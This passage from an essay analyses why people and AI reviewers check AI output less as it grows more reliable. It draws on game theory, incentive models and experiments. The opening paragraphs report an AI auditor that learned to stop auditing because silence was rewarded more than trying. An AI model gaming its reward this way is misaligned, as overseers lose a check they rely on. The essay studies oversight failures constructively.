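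This looks like a small case of the verifier's dilemma, but it may have another explanation. At the end of that run, 59.8% of the solver's responses to problems held back from training were still faulty programs, so errors were far from rare, at least on those problems. The auditor may have gone quiet because it was poor at writing tests that exposed bugs, so that staying silent earned more than trying and failing. A second fixed scheme, which rewarded simple correctness, kept the auditor active, so its silence depended on the particular rewards.

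With rewards that changed during training, faulty programs fell from 61.9% of responses to 28.6%, mostly because the solver learned to decline problems it was likely to get wrong. The auditor caught fewer bugs than under the simple scheme. Agarwal and colleagues ran each set-up only once, so the experiment shows that an auditor can stop auditing under plausible rewards but gives little evidence of how often this would happen.

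### Several checkers and a deliberate cheat

Mamageishvili and Felten extend their model to *N* checkers, any one of whom can expose a false claim. Those who find it share the deposit equally. If nobody checks, every checker loses *L*. The checkers all have the same costs, decide at the same time, and check with the same probability, *p*.

The cheat doesn't care how many people check, only whether anybody does. Nobody checks with probability (1 − *p*)^*N*, so cheating and honesty pay equally well when

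(1 − *p*)^*N* × *G* = [1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*] × *R*

The chance that at least one person checks is therefore *G* / (*R* + *G*). Adding checkers does not change this chance, because each person then checks less often.

Mamageishvili and Felten illustrate this with a rollup that holds $1 billion. A check costs $1, the deposit behind each claim is $1 million, and each checker stands to lose $100,000. The first three columns below come from their results. The last column is the cheating rate multiplied by the chance that nobody checks, which is about one in a thousand in every row.

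| Checkers (*N*) | How often each one checks | False claims per million | False claims that nobody checks, per billion claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.9% | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 96.8% | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| 5 | 74.8% | 3.7 | 3.7 |
| 12 | 43.7% | 5.3 | 5.3 |

With twelve checkers, the system fails nearly six times as often as with one, even though the twelve do more work in total. Between them they carry out about five checks per claim, and the chance that at least one of them checks is still 99.9%. In a worked example, Mamageishvili and Felten give a much higher failure rate for twelve checkers than the one used here, about 3.4 per million, but their figure appears to count the false claims that somebody catches.

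With more checkers, cheating becomes more common because each one expects to gain less from a check. Somebody else will probably catch a false claim, and whoever catches it has to share the reward, so more claims must be false before a check is worth its cost. In the smaller example with the £50 deposit, going from one checker to ten cuts each person's checking rate from 80% to 15%. False claims rise from 1% to 2.6% of all claims, and undetected false claims rise from 0.2% to 0.5%.

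Mamageishvili and Felten recommend using as few checkers as possible, plus some spares because checkers sometimes go offline. If two of the twelve drop out unexpectedly, the chance that nobody checks rises from 0.1% to about 0.3%. A system with one checker has no protection while that checker is offline.

Liu and Zeng (2025), in *Games in Public Announcement*, give the opposite advice, that adding checkers can reduce losses. Their model differs in how it treats a checker who approves a false claim without looking. Such a checker pays a fine if somebody else exposes the claim but collects the ordinary reward if nobody does. A colleague's check can therefore hurt a lazy checker as well as protect them, which gives them more reason to look. Mamageishvili and Felten also include such a fine, but assume it is smaller than the loss when a false claim passes.

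The premise that other people's checks protect me therefore depends partly on the rules. It holds for the ten teams, because a team that ticked the box without reading the report suffers nothing if another team finds the mistake. The protection would be weaker if the company penalised every team that had approved the faulty version.

### Several checkers and accidental errors

In the models so far, checking continues because the cheat cheats more when checking falls. Conway, So and colleagues (2024), in *opML*, describe a system that lets people run AI models away from a blockchain and post the outputs on it, relying on watchers to dispute false ones. They point out that if a cheat instead keeps its rate of cheating just below *c* / (*R* + *L*), a rational checker never checks and so never catches it. In the £50 example, a cheat who falsified 0.9% of claims would gain an average of £1.80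 per claim without any risk.

A real cheat would find it hard to hold back once the checks have stopped, since it could gain much more by cheating every time. An AI system that errs by accident would not err more often just because the checks had stopped, so nothing prompts the checkers to resume.

The sociologist Andreas Diekmann described the resulting game in 1985 and called it the volunteer's dilemma. One person can protect everyone by taking on some effort or risk, and each person hopes that somebody else will do it. Bergstrom, Garratt and Leo (2017), in *Let Me, or Let George?*, give the example of a driver who passes a broken traffic light on a busy road and wonders whether to phone the authorities. The effort is wasted if another driver has already called, but if everybody assumes this has happened, the light stays broken.

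In the case of AI outputs, each of *N* reviewers can pay *c* to check an output, and a single check finds whatever is wrong. If nobody checks, each reviewer loses *L* with probability *q*. A reviewer's own check makes a difference only when all the others skip. If each reviewer checks with probability *p*, the others all skip with probability (1 − *p*)^(*N* − 1). Checking and skipping cost the same when

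*c* = *qL* × (1 − *p*)^(*N* − 1)

For nobody to check, all *N* reviewers have to skip, so

chance that nobody checks = (*c* / *qL*)^(*N* / (*N* − 1))

This holds for two or more reviewers when *c* is less than *qL*. Under the same condition, a lone reviewer always checks, having nobody else to rely on. Suppose a check costs £5, a missed error costs each reviewer £1,000, and 2% of outputs are wrong. A reviewer who knew nobody else was checking would pay £5 to avoid an average loss of £20.

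| Reviewers (*N*) | How often each one checks | Chance that nobody checks | Wrong outputs that pass, as a share of all outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 75% | 6% | 0.13% |
| 5 | 29% | 18% | 0.35% |
| 10 | 14% | 21% | 0.43% |

Each reviewer in a bigger group is less likely to check, and this outweighs the larger number of reviewers. With very many reviewers, the chance that nobody checks approaches *c* / *qL*, which is 25% here. Adding reviewers therefore lowers the chance that somebody checks when errors are accidental, whereas it did not change that chance against a deliberate cheat.

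The reviewers also gain nothing from relying on one another. Weesie and Franzen (1998) note in *Cost Sharing in a Volunteer's Dilemma* that each person does no better in this equilibrium than by volunteering every time. In the example, each reviewer loses an average of £5 per output, partly from checking and partly from missed errors. Ten reviewers together lose £50, although one of them could have protected everybody for £5. In *Volunteer's Dilemma*, Diekmann (1985) pointed out the same low payoff and argued that the question of what a rational player should do has a definite answer only if the players can talk to each other freely.

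### When nobody checks at all

If the AI system improves until 0.4% of its outputs are wrong, an unchecked output costs each reviewer £4 on average. A check costs £5, so no reviewer checks, however many there are. Yet ten reviewers together lose £40 per output and would gain £35 by paying for one check. The table shows the results for ten reviewers as the AI system improves.

| Outputs that are wrong (*q*) | Average loss to all ten if nobody checks | Chance that nobody checks | Wrong outputs that pass, as a share of all outputs |
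|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | £1,000 | 4% | 0.36% |
| 2% | £200 | 21% | 0.43% |
| 1% | £100 | 46% | 0.46% |
| 0.4% | £40 | 100% | 0.40% |
| 0.1% | £10 | 100% | 0.10% |
| 0.04% | £4 | 100% | 0.04% |

When the error rate is above *c* / *L*, which is 0.5% here, each reviewer checks some of the time. Below *c* / (*NL*), or 0.05%, the ten reviewers' combined expected loss from an unchecked output is less than the cost of one check, so the group is better off not checking. Between these two rates, the verifier's dilemma harms the group, because nobody checks even though a check would save the reviewers more in total than it costs. This range widens as the group grows, because each added reviewer increases the total loss from an error without giving any individual more reason to check.

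Reviewers also lose out above the band, though less completely. As *q* falls from 10% to 0.4%, the AI system becomes 25 times more reliable, but the share of outputs that are wrong and pass unchecked rises from 0.36% to 0.40%. Reviewers check so much less that they cancel out the whole improvement, and better AI makes the group safer only once they have stopped checking entirely.

The market report's 1% error rate falls inside the band, which for the ten teams runs from 0.25% to 2.5%. If the loss were £10,000 per team instead of £2,000, each team would check about 7% of reports, and 46% of reports would go out unchecked.

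These figures assume that the reviewers know the error rate, bear equal costs and consider nothing else. Weesie and Franzen asked students at the University of Berne to choose in hypothetical dilemmas of this kind, and the game's numerical predictions did not fit the answers well. Its qualitative prediction that people volunteer more often when volunteers split the cost did better. In the example with 2% errors, splitting the check among all who volunteer would reduce the chance that none of the ten reviewers does so from 21% to about 8%. Even in a very large group, splitting the check would not reduce this chance to zero.

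Some people would also rather do the job themselves than leave it to others. Bergstrom and colleagues put students in groups of two to eight and gave a $10 bonus to all but one member of each group. Any of the others could give up a small sum so that this person received a payment too, and one donor was enough. Between 15% and 36% of the students volunteered at the first possible moment, as though they wanted to be the donor. The share was lowest when giving cost $4 and was anonymous, and highest when it cost $1 and everyone in the room would learn the donor's name.

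If 15% of reviewers felt the same way about checking, a random group of ten would have about an 80% chance of including at least one of them. At 36%, the chance would be 99%. A few such people could keep a large group safe, which may be why Wikipedia and blood banks do not run out of volunteers. But checking an AI-written report is duller than helping an unlucky student, and it has to be done every week. Reviewers whose checks leave no record also don't get the recognition that encouraged students to give when giving cost little.

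### What it takes to rely on one named reviewer

The main objection to the volunteer's dilemma as a prediction is that it assumes all reviewers behave alike. The same game also has ten equilibria, one for each reviewer, in which that reviewer always checks and the other nine never do. If 2% of outputs contain errors, a reviewer who knows that the others will skip saves £15 on average by checking, and the others have no reason to check too. Each output then gets one check, which costs £5, so the other nine do no harm by skipping.

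This also works against a deliberate cheat, but less completely. Liu and Zeng find equilibria in which some checkers are active part of the time and the rest never check. Nobody checks every claim, because a checker who did would deter all cheating and then have no reason to continue. Where several of these equilibria exist, those with fewer active checkers have less cheating. In the £50 example, 1% of claims are false with one active checker among ten, compared with 2.6% when all ten are equally active.

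The first requirement is that everyone knows who the checker is. If each of the ten reviewers thinks it is somebody else, nobody checks. Reviewers who can talk to each other can settle this quickly, but organisations that buy the same AI model may never meet. Reviewing in sequence would also work if each reviewer could see whether the earlier ones had checked. The last reviewer would check if nobody else had, and the others would count on that. This fails if reviewers can see only a ticked box that looks the same whether or not anyone read the output. Rollups have the same problem. Mamageishvili and Felten note that a checker who finds nothing wrong posts nothing, just like one who never looked.

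The other checkers must also be able to stay idle safely. Liu and Zeng show that with two checkers, one can leave all the work to the other only if the penalty for inaction is small enough. The fine for approving a false claim that the other checker exposes, plus the idle checker's share of the ordinary reward, must be at most half the reward for exposing a false claim. A bigger fine gives the idle checker a reason to check too. Free-riding is safest for those with nothing at stake. When Mamageishvili and Felten add an outside watcher with no deposit to a system with one regular checker, the watcher never checks, even though it could claim the cheat's deposit by doing so.

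A single reviewer can also fall ill, make a mistake or be dishonest. Reynouard and colleagues raise this objection to an earlier proposal for blockchains, in which the designer sends each participant a personal recommendation on what to do. The designer must know exactly how many participants are faulty and how many are selfish, and the scheme can fail if one key participant is lost. Reynouard and colleagues instead look for behavior that remains an equilibrium for any number of faulty and selfish participants up to a set limit. In a standard protocol where participants vote on each block, they find that only free-riding meets this condition. Honest checking can meet it if they add fines and deliberate errors.

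Finally, the reviewer must have enough to lose. At an error rate of 0.4%, naming one of the ten changes nothing by itself, because that person would still spend £5 on checking to save an average of £4. Checking would be worthwhile only if the reviewer bore more than £1,250 of the loss from each missed error, rather than £1,000. For the market report, the team in charge would have to bear more than £5,000, two and a half times what a missed error costs it now.

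## Checking cost and the error rate at which checking stops

A reviewer who works alone has nobody to free-ride on, but may still have a reason to stop checking. Even a check that finds every mistake is worth its cost only while the error rate *q* is above the break-even rate, *c* / *L*. For one team reading the market report, the break-even rate is 2.5%, so even if that team were its only reader, it would skip the check when 1% of reports are wrong.

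Most checks, however, can be more or less thorough. A reviewer can skim a draft for two minutes or spend an hour tracing its figures, and has to decide when to stop.

### How long a lone reviewer keeps looking

Lijo treats checking as a search and borrows a formula that B. O. Koopman worked out for the US Navy in the 1940s. Let *k* be the average time it takes to find an error that is there, *r* the time it takes to repair, and *D* the time it costs later if it gets through, whoever has to spend that time. The chance of finding an existing error within *V* minutes is

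1 − e^(−*V* / *k*)

The early minutes therefore find more than the late ones. After *V* minutes, the share of drafts with an unfound error has fallen from *q* to *q* × e^(−*V* / *k*). The chance that the next minute finds an error is this share divided by *k*, and each find saves *D* − *r* minutes. Another minute of checking saves more than a minute only while

share of drafts with an unfound error > *k* / (*D* − *r*)

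In Lijo's earlier example, finding an error takes five minutes, repairing it takes ten, and missing it wastes ten hours. The right-hand side is then 5/590, which gives the threshold of 0.85%. A reviewer never starts checking if the share of drafts with errors is below this threshold, and otherwise checks until the share falls to 0.85%. The table applies Lijo's formulas to this example.

| Drafts that are wrong (*q*) | Minutes of checking per draft | Drafts that go out wrong | Average minutes per draft lost to checking, repairs and missed errors |
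|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 15.8 | 0.85% | 22.8 |
| 10% | 12.3 | 0.85% | 18.3 |
| 2% | 4.3 | 0.85% | 9.5 |
| 1% | 0.8 | 0.85% | 5.9 |
| 0.5% | 0 | 0.5% | 3.0 |
| 0.1% | 0 | 0.1% | 0.6 |

Above the break-even rate, a better AI saves a lone reviewer time but does not reduce the number of errors that reach the reader. Lowering the AI's error rate from 10% to 1%, for example, saves the reviewer eleven and a half minutes per draft. The result was similar for the ten reviewers in the volunteer's dilemma, except that they gained nothing.

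The escape rate is exactly constant only under Lijo's assumptions, which include at most one error per draft and a reviewer who keeps reading for the planned time even after finding it. If the reviewer stops on finding an error, the share of drafts that go out wrong rises slightly as the AI improves, from 0.60% when 30% of drafts are wrong to 0.84% when 2% are.

The reviewer also has to know *q*, and underestimating it wastes more time than overestimating it. Suppose more than 8.5% of drafts are wrong and the reviewer believes the rate is a tenth of that. The reviewer then spends about 12 minutes less on each draft, but the total loss, including the time other people spend on missed errors, rises by 33.5 minutes. A reviewer who believes the rate is ten times too high wastes only about 7 minutes. Somebody would have to check 352 drafts and find no errors to be 95% confident that the rate is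 below 0.85%.

### A test with AI reviewers

Lijo tested parts of this model on an AI reviewer, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5. Each brief gave the revenue, net income and operating margin of three companies, taken from documents filed after Anthropic had collected Sonnet's training data. Sonnet could look up one line of a company's accounts at a time, and nine look-ups covered the whole brief. The prompt set the time for a look-up at 3 minutes and the time lost to a missed error at 10 hours. Checking a whole brief therefore took 27 minutes and was worthwhile when more than 27/600, or 4.5%, of briefs were wrong.

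Lijo told Sonnet the true error rate in 120 reviews, and in 96% of them Sonnet made either no look-ups or all nine. When 2% of briefs were wrong, it checked nothing in three out of four reviews. At 5%, where a full check takes 27 minutes and skipping it loses an average of 30, Sonnet checked everything in 54% of reviews. At 10% and above, it checked everything in every review.

The search model predicts that checking declines gradually, which would have worked slightly better for Sonnet. One look-up caught 32% of the errors that Lijo had planted, and three caught 48%. At an error rate of 5%, a single look-up would have taken about 23 minutes on average, including time lost to the errors it missed. Sonnet seems to have compared only full checking with no checking, which makes checking stop abruptly as the AI improves.

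In the test where Lijo understated the drafter's error rate tenfold, the prompt gave Sonnet a rate of 3%, below the break-even rate for checking, but 12 of the 40 briefs were wrong. Nine of those 12 reached the client, compared with none when the prompt gave the true rate of 30%. Measured in minutes, as in the prompt, the false figure saved 21 minutes of checking per brief and lost 135 minutes to missed errors.

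A warning to treat claims about the drafter's record as unverified hardly helped, and 7 of the 12 wrong briefs still got through. In 26 of the 40 reviews with the warning, Sonnet described the 3% figure as unverified and then looked up nothing. It corrected a wrong figure whenever it looked up a line that exposed it, so the missed errors came from not checking those lines rather than from misjudging the evidence.

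This is a small experiment by one author on one model. The prompt gave Sonnet its costs and Sonnet did the arithmetic, so the result is weak evidence about people, who rarely know what a missed error costs. Planted errors can also be easier to spot than natural ones. Nine look-ups always found the error, so no errors escaped where Sonnet checked, and the experiment couldn't test the prediction that escaped errors stay constant as the AI improves.

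### Why paying for accuracy stops working

An employee who checks AI output usually bears little of the loss from a missed error, so the employer has to give them a reason to check. Suppose the company hires one analyst to check the market report for all ten teams. It can't see whether the analyst checks, so it pays a bonus for every report that turns out to be right. An analyst who passes on the AI's report unread earns the bonus 99% of the time. Checking raises this to 100%, which adds only 1% of the bonus to the analyst's expected pay, so the bonus has to be £5,000 to cover £50 of work. The company must pay it on every correct report, including those the analyst didn't check.

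In 2025, Bastani and Cachon named this problem the human-AI contracting paradox. The table shows how it affects the company, which loses £20,000 across the ten teams when a wrong report gets through.

| Reports that are wrong (*q*) | Bonus needed per correct report (*c* / *q*) | Average loss per report if nobody checks | Company's cheaper option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | £250 | £4,000 | Pay for checking |
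| 5% | £1,000 | £1,000 | Either |
| 3% | £1,667 | £600 | Accept the errors |
| 1% | £5,000 | £200 | Accept the errors |
| 0.25% | £20,000 | £50 | Accept the errors |

A check is worth its £50 cost to the company when more than 0.25% of reports are wrong. But the company stops paying for accuracy when the error rate falls to 5%, the square root of *c* / *NL*. Between those two rates, it goes without checks that would save more than they cost.

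The table also shows why a company might prefer a worse AI. Leaving out the cost of repairs, a system that is wrong 20% of the time costs £250 per report in bonuses, while one that is wrong 3% of the time costs £600 in missed errors. Knowledge at Wharton lists preferring a worse AI among the rational responses that Bastani and Cachon identify, along with delaying adopting AI and accepting occasional failures.

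Yin, Su and Li prove more general results in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*. In their model, a worker chooses how much effort to put in, and more effort catches a larger share of the AI's errors. The employer sees only which finished outputs are right. If pay rises linearly with accuracy and the worker cares only about the average payment, that payment must be at least *C* / *q*, where *C* depends on how much effort the employer wants.

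A cleverer payment rule might pay little for 90% accuracy and a great deal for the last percentage point. According to the paper's second theorem, this lowers the total payment, but the payment still grows without limit as the error rate *q* approaches zero. To keep someone working when the outputs are already nearly perfect, pay has to rise with accuracy, and rise more steeply the closer the outputs are to perfect. Adding up these increases gives a minimum payment of *C* × log(1/*q*). This minimum grows far more slowly than 1/*q*, increasing by the same amount each time the error rate falls to a tenth.

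### Spot checks, agreement and other ways out

Random spot checks reduce what the company spends on inspections, but not what it pays the analyst. If it inspects one report in ten and pays the bonus only on those, the analyst is a tenth as likely to be rewarded for checking. The bonus then has to rise from £5,000 to £50,000, which leaves the average payment per report unchanged. Testing the analyst on reports whose correct figures the company already knows also fails, because the AI gets 99% of those right too, and an analyst who copies its answers passes nearly every test.

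Paying two analysts when their answers agree is no better. If one of them checks, the other can copy the AI and will disagree only when the AI is wrong, so the benefit of checking is again multiplied by *q*. If neither checks, they always agree, and an analyst who started checking would lose the bonus whenever they corrected an error. Yin, Su and Li treat the other reviewers' behavior as random noise, but reviewers who all start from the same AI draft will tend to agree on its mistakes.

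Peer prediction methods are subtler ways of scoring workers against one another when nobody knows the right answers. *Evaluating LLM-Contaminated Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (2025) adapts them to paid online work in which some people may submit AI output as their own. These methods need an honest worker's answers to contain information that copying could not supply. There is little such information when a careful reviewer and a careless one submit the same report 99 times out of 100.

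The second theorem's proof requires one pay rule to work at every error rate, which limits the theorem in practice. An employer who rewrites the rule as the AI improves could pay for long runs of reports without a mistake. When 1% of reports are wrong, an analyst who never checks has a 37% chance of 100 correct reports in a row. A bonus of about £7,900 for such a run, or £79 per report, would make checking all of them worthwhile. But 100 weekly reports take nearly two years, and at an error rate of 0.1% the run would have to be about ten times as long. If a mistake were found early in the run, the analyst would lose the bonus and have no reason to check the rest.

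The theorems also don't cover a bonus for each correction rather than for each correct report. At an error rate of 1%, the company would pay the £5,000 once in a hundred reports, or £50 per report on average. But at 0.1%, an analyst would wait about 19 years for the £50,000, which few people would accept in place of a salary. Anyone who could influence the AI's drafts would also gain by making them worse. Yin, Su and Li propose inserting known errors, so that the reward for checking no longer depends on how often the AI is wrong.

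The theorems also assume that pay can't fall below zero. If the company could fine the analyst £5,000 for each missed error, which few employment contracts allow, it would need to pay only a modest salary.

AI can raise the pay needed to sustain careful work even if *q* stays the same. Fahn, Li and Sun (2026), in *Toward a Bad Job Economy*, assume that AI makes a passable result much easier to achieve and a reliable one only a little easier. In their model, the pay needed for careful work is the cost of the extra effort divided by the chance that careless work fails. Suppose the worker's effort costs £60 for careful work and £20 for careless work, and careless work fails 10% of the time. The firm has to pay £400. If AI cuts the two costs to £50 and £5, the gap widens from £40 to £45 and the pay needed rises to £450. Firms may then settle for low-paid, careless work even where careful work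 would create more value in total, and their profits can fall as a result.

Yin, Su and Li tested their scheme only in simulations, and nobody has shown that pay fails in quite this way among real reviewers. *Bias in the Loop* (2025) comes closer with an experiment in which people corrected AI-suggested labels. Offering bonuses to the top performers made no meaningful difference to how well participants did. The result fits the theory, but a bonus that only the best can win may fail for other reasons. People with a more negative view of AI corrected its labels more often and were more accurate overall, although they also changed more labels that had been right.

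### When checking less is a sensible saving

This decline is not a problem if the person deciding whether to check bears the whole loss and knows the error rate, because a check that almost never finds anything is worth little. Lijo's experiment includes such a case. Claude Haiku 5.5, a smaller model, wrote the drafts, and 140 of its briefs contained no errors before Lijo planted any. At the prompt's prices, about 67 clean briefs would have been enough to justify skipping the review. Having Haiku draft and Sonnet check cost 2.2 times as much as having Sonnet write the brief alone, and neither arrangement let an error through.

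The person deciding whether to check often bears only part of the loss from a missed error. In the search example, a missed error wastes ten hours. If only one of those hours falls on the reviewer, the reviewer's break-even error rate is 5/50, or 10%, instead of 0.85%. When 9% of drafts are wrong, this reviewer checks nothing, and missed errors waste an average of 54 minutes per draft across everyone affected. Checking for as long as it saved time overall would have cut the total to about 18 minutes.

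Huang and colleagues show that under these conditions a more capable AI can make a worker's results worse, even though nobody in their model free-rides or misjudges the AI. A better AI leads workers who used to do a task by hand to delegate it. Workers who are good at spotting errors verify the output, but those who are bad at it gain little from trying, so they accept the output unchecked. The extra failures may leave the institution worse off than when those workers did the task by hand.

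Lijo suggests weighing such a trade by dividing the time saved by the number of extra errors. In an experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues, consultants worked on a task that the researchers had chosen because GPT-4 handled it badly. Without AI, 84.5% of them got it right, and the average time was 37.7 minutes. With GPT-4, 70.6% got it right in an average of 30.9 minutes, and with GPT-4 and some training in how to prompt it, 60.0% did in 26.2 minutes. By Lijo's calculation, using GPT-4 was worthwhile only if catching and undoing a wrong answer took less than the equivalent of about 48 minutes of a consultant's time. The consultants may have trusted GPT-4 too much, or they may have seen that little was at stake in an experiment, but we can't tell which from the published results.

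A wrong belief about the error rate can turn a saving into a loss, even for someone who bears the whole loss. Qi and Wang (2026), in *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration*, model a worker with limited time who can either take more care over each project or take on more projects. If the worker judges the AI correctly, a better AI always improves the total result, because the worker is right to spend less time on each project. A worker who overrates the AI withdraws too much effort, and over some range a better AI makes the total result worse. Underrating the AI only slows the improvement. In Lijo's figures, too, over-trust is worse than under-trust.

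The objection gets stronger as the AI improves. As long as a missed error in the market report costs the company £20,000, the waste from leaving a report unchecked falls from £150 when 1% of reports are wrong to nothing when 0.25% are.

The loss from an error may grow as errors become rarer, because companies tend to give more important work to systems that have proved reliable. Suppose the error rate drops to 0.1% and the company starts using the report for decisions where a mistake costs £200,000. An unchecked report still loses the company £200 on average, so a £50 check is as valuable as it was before. But if the company pays for accuracy, the bonus needed to get the check done rises from £5,000 to £50,000. A decline in checking is therefore harmful when losses grow about as fast as errors become rare.

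Some outputs can also be worth checking even when the average error rate is below the break-even rate. Suppose a tenth of reports cover unfamiliar markets and 8.2% of those are wrong, compared with 0.2% of the rest, so that 1% are wrong overall. A team with a break-even rate of 2.5% would check nothing if it knew only the average. If it could tell the two kinds apart, it would check only the tenth on unfamiliar markets and catch 82% of all errors. Knowledge at Wharton accordingly recommends AI that is predictably strong at some tasks and weak at others over AI that is equally reliable at everything.

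### What cheaper AI checking changes

A lower *c* reduces the break-even rate in proportion, so checking stays worthwhile for longer as the AI improves. It also reduces the share of drafts that go out wrong, which a more accurate AI does not. In the search example with 10% of drafts wrong, a tool that halves the time needed to find an error cuts checking from 12.3 to 7.9 minutes per draft and the share that go out wrong from 0.85% to 0.42%. The Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative's *Why Adding a Human Doesn’t Automatically Make AI Better* reports that Cachon likewise expects anything that makes inspection faster or easier to improve outcomes, and mentions AI tools that help people audit AI output.

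Such tools already exist for code. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) describes an AI reviewer that examines every proposed change to OpenAI's code. Even with a small fraction of the computation used to write the code, the reviewer found a large share of the serious bugs in a test set. The set contained only bugs that people had already confirmed, so the test doesn't measure how many unknown bugs the reviewer would miss. Cutting the reviewer's computation reduced its performance more on AI-written code than on human-written code.

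Besides the computing bill, *c* includes the time people spend looking into whatever the reviewer reports. Trębacz and colleagues designed their reviewer to raise an issue only if the expected benefit exceeds the human time needed to verify it plus the damage from a possible false alarm, and they accept that it will miss some real bugs as a result. Programmers changed their code after 52.7% of the reviewer's comments, so nearly half took up someone's attention without leading to a change.

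Cheap AI checks can also make human review cost the reviewer more than it saves. Suppose ten teams rely on the same market reports, 5% of which are wrong, and one team reads each report before the others use it. Checking a report costs that team £50 and saves it £100 on average, so it checks, and no errors get through. The company then adds an AI reviewer that catches 60% of the errors. About 2% of the reports that reach the team are still wrong, so checking would save it only £40 per report, and it stops. The team is better off than before, but the ten teams together now lose about £400 per report to missed errors, where previously they lost nothing. The company would have done better without the AI reviewer, unless it could persuade the team to keep checking.

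Trębacz and colleagues warn that teams could start to treat a clean AI review as a guarantee. At OpenAI, the benefit of AI review seems to have outweighed this risk so far, since they report that fewer accepted changes have later needed bug fixes.

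## How checking can fall over time without being noticed

The verifier's dilemma predicts how much people check, but it does not by itself predict that they will check less over time. Each of the ten reviewers can pay £5 to check an output and loses £1,000 if a mistake gets through. When 2% of outputs are wrong, each reviewer checks 14% of the time in equilibrium. The equilibrium does not describe change over time, so this rate stays the same unless something else changes first.

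The AI's error rate may fall below the break-even rate, which is 0.5% for these ten reviewers. Reviewers may also come to believe the rate is low after a long time without finding an error. They may copy colleagues who skip checks, or their attention may slip while they still intend to check.

Skipping spreads by imitation only where reviewers can see their colleagues do it, for example when somebody signs off a 20-page draft two minutes after receiving it. *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* simulates this case. Managers and clients who see only a column of ticks may still notice nothing. If reviewers also see only the ticks, they will assume that their colleagues are checking, which encourages conformists to check and free-riders to skip.

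### What a run of clean checks teaches a reviewer

The numbers in this example are an illustration, not measurements. A reviewer starts with no idea how reliable the AI is and treats every error rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely, which statisticians call a uniform prior. After *n* checks that find *k* errors, the error rate the reviewer expects is

(*k* + 1) / (*n* + 2)

If the checks find nothing, this figure falls below 0.5% at the 199th check. The reviewer then stops, because the next check would cost £5 and the reviewer expects it to save slightly less than that.

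| Clean checks in a row | Error rate the reviewer expects | Highest rate still possible at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 4.5% | 13.9% |
| 50 | 1.9% | 5.8% |
| 199 | 0.5% | 1.5% |
| 598 | 0.2% | 0.5% |

The last column follows the rule Lijo uses for certifying a low error rate. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than 0.5% takes about 600 clean checks, three times as many as the reviewer did before stopping.

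Reviewers can fairly easily stop checking when it is still worthwhile. If 1% of outputs are wrong, which is twice the break-even rate, a reviewer has a 14% chance of finding no errors in the first 199 checks and stopping there. Others find an error or two and stop later, after a long run without errors. Altogether, about one in five reviewers stops at some point. They then collect no more evidence that could correct their underestimate of the error rate, whereas a reviewer who overestimates it keeps checking and finds out.

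A reviewer who thought ahead would keep checking past 199, because each check also helps them decide whether later outputs need checking. In a group, though, everyone can learn from a colleague's check, so each reviewer has a reason to leave the extra checking to someone else.

Ten reviewers who check different outputs and pool their results reach the stopping point after about 20 checks each. Together they have as much evidence as the lone reviewer had, but each has seen only a tenth of it. The rest is only as reliable as their colleagues' claims to have really checked.

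Suppose all ten have stopped checking and a new version of the AI raises the error rate to 2%. Their 199 clean checks were of the old version, but no one is checking the new one, so no one learns that those results are out of date.

People seem to check less over time. *Overreliance on AI in Information-seeking from Video Content* (2026) describes an experiment in which participants answered questions about videos over three rounds and could watch the relevant segment or ask an AI assistant. Between the first round and the third, the share who watched the segment first fell by 10% for short videos and 6% for long ones, while the share who went straight to the AI rose by 15% and 17% respectively. Three rounds are too few to show where the trend would end, and growing impatience could explain it just as well as growing trust. More participants checked the assistant's answers against the video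 when the answers were deceptive, but for short videos the share was still only 15.7%, compared with 7.9% when the assistant was helpful.

### Why silence misleads

"No fault reported" can mean that somebody checked the output and found it sound, or that nobody checked it. Wilcox warned in 2015 that silence from Bitcoin miners is ambiguous in the same way. Mamageishvili and Felten consider a version of their rollup game in which checkers can watch one another before deciding whether to post a challenge. They suggest that a checker who sees nobody else posting may be less inclined to post, although this silence also makes it more likely that somebody will expose a false claim at the last second and collect from everyone who stayed quiet. The ten reviewers don't face this risk, because no rival can collect from them for staying quiet.

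A reviewer who assumes an output is sound because nobody has reported a fault in it will become too confident. Suppose 2% of outputs are wrong, and the reviewers mark every output as checked but actually check only one in five. After 199 outputs, there is a 45% chance that nobody has reported a fault. If they had checked every output, that chance would have been under 2%. A new colleague who reads the record as 199 clean checks will expect an error rate of just under 0.5% and see no point in checking. But the team made only about 40 checks, which would justify an estimate of 2.4%.

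A longer record doesn't help the new colleague, because as long as the team continues in this way, it will report faults in about 0.4% of outputs, which is below the break-even rate. If the new colleague also stops checking, the team will report even fewer faults, and the AI will appear to have improved.

An error can also go unreported because somebody ran a check that could not have found it. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a controlled study of 36 people who oversaw a coding agent. They were confident but missed defects that produced no visible failure, because they ran generic checks instead of looking for evidence of what might have gone wrong. They would have truthfully reported that they had checked the work.

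User satisfaction is not much better as evidence. *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026) recorded how often people looked at the sources that AI chat systems gave for their answers. ChatGPT's users looked most often, but they hovered over a reference only about 22% of the time and clicked on one about 12% of the time. Satisfaction stayed high, even with systems whose references were less accurate. A company that surveyed these users would learn little about how many answers were wrong.

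Once nobody checks, people discover errors only through their consequences. Suppose the ten reviewers receive 20 outputs a week, 2% are wrong, and people trace one missed error in twenty back to the output that caused it. The first traced error then comes, on average, after 1,000 outputs, or 50 weeks. By then, 20 wrong outputs have gone out and the ten reviewers have lost about £200,000 in total, whereas checking each output once would have cost £5,000.

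If only 1% of outputs were wrong, the wait for the first warning would be 100 weeks, but the AI would still have produced about 20 wrong outputs by then. A more accurate AI therefore gives people longer to grow comfortable without reducing the damage done before the first warning. The wait is even longer when consequences take time to appear, as with a bad investment.

### Why people miss rare errors even when they look

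Reviewers can also miss more errors without deciding to skip anything. In 2005, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had people search images for a target and varied how often one was present. People missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one and 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. Later experiments have found this "low-prevalence effect" in tasks from searching for letters to reading medical images, and *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* lists airport screeners and drivers looking for road hazards among the people it affects.

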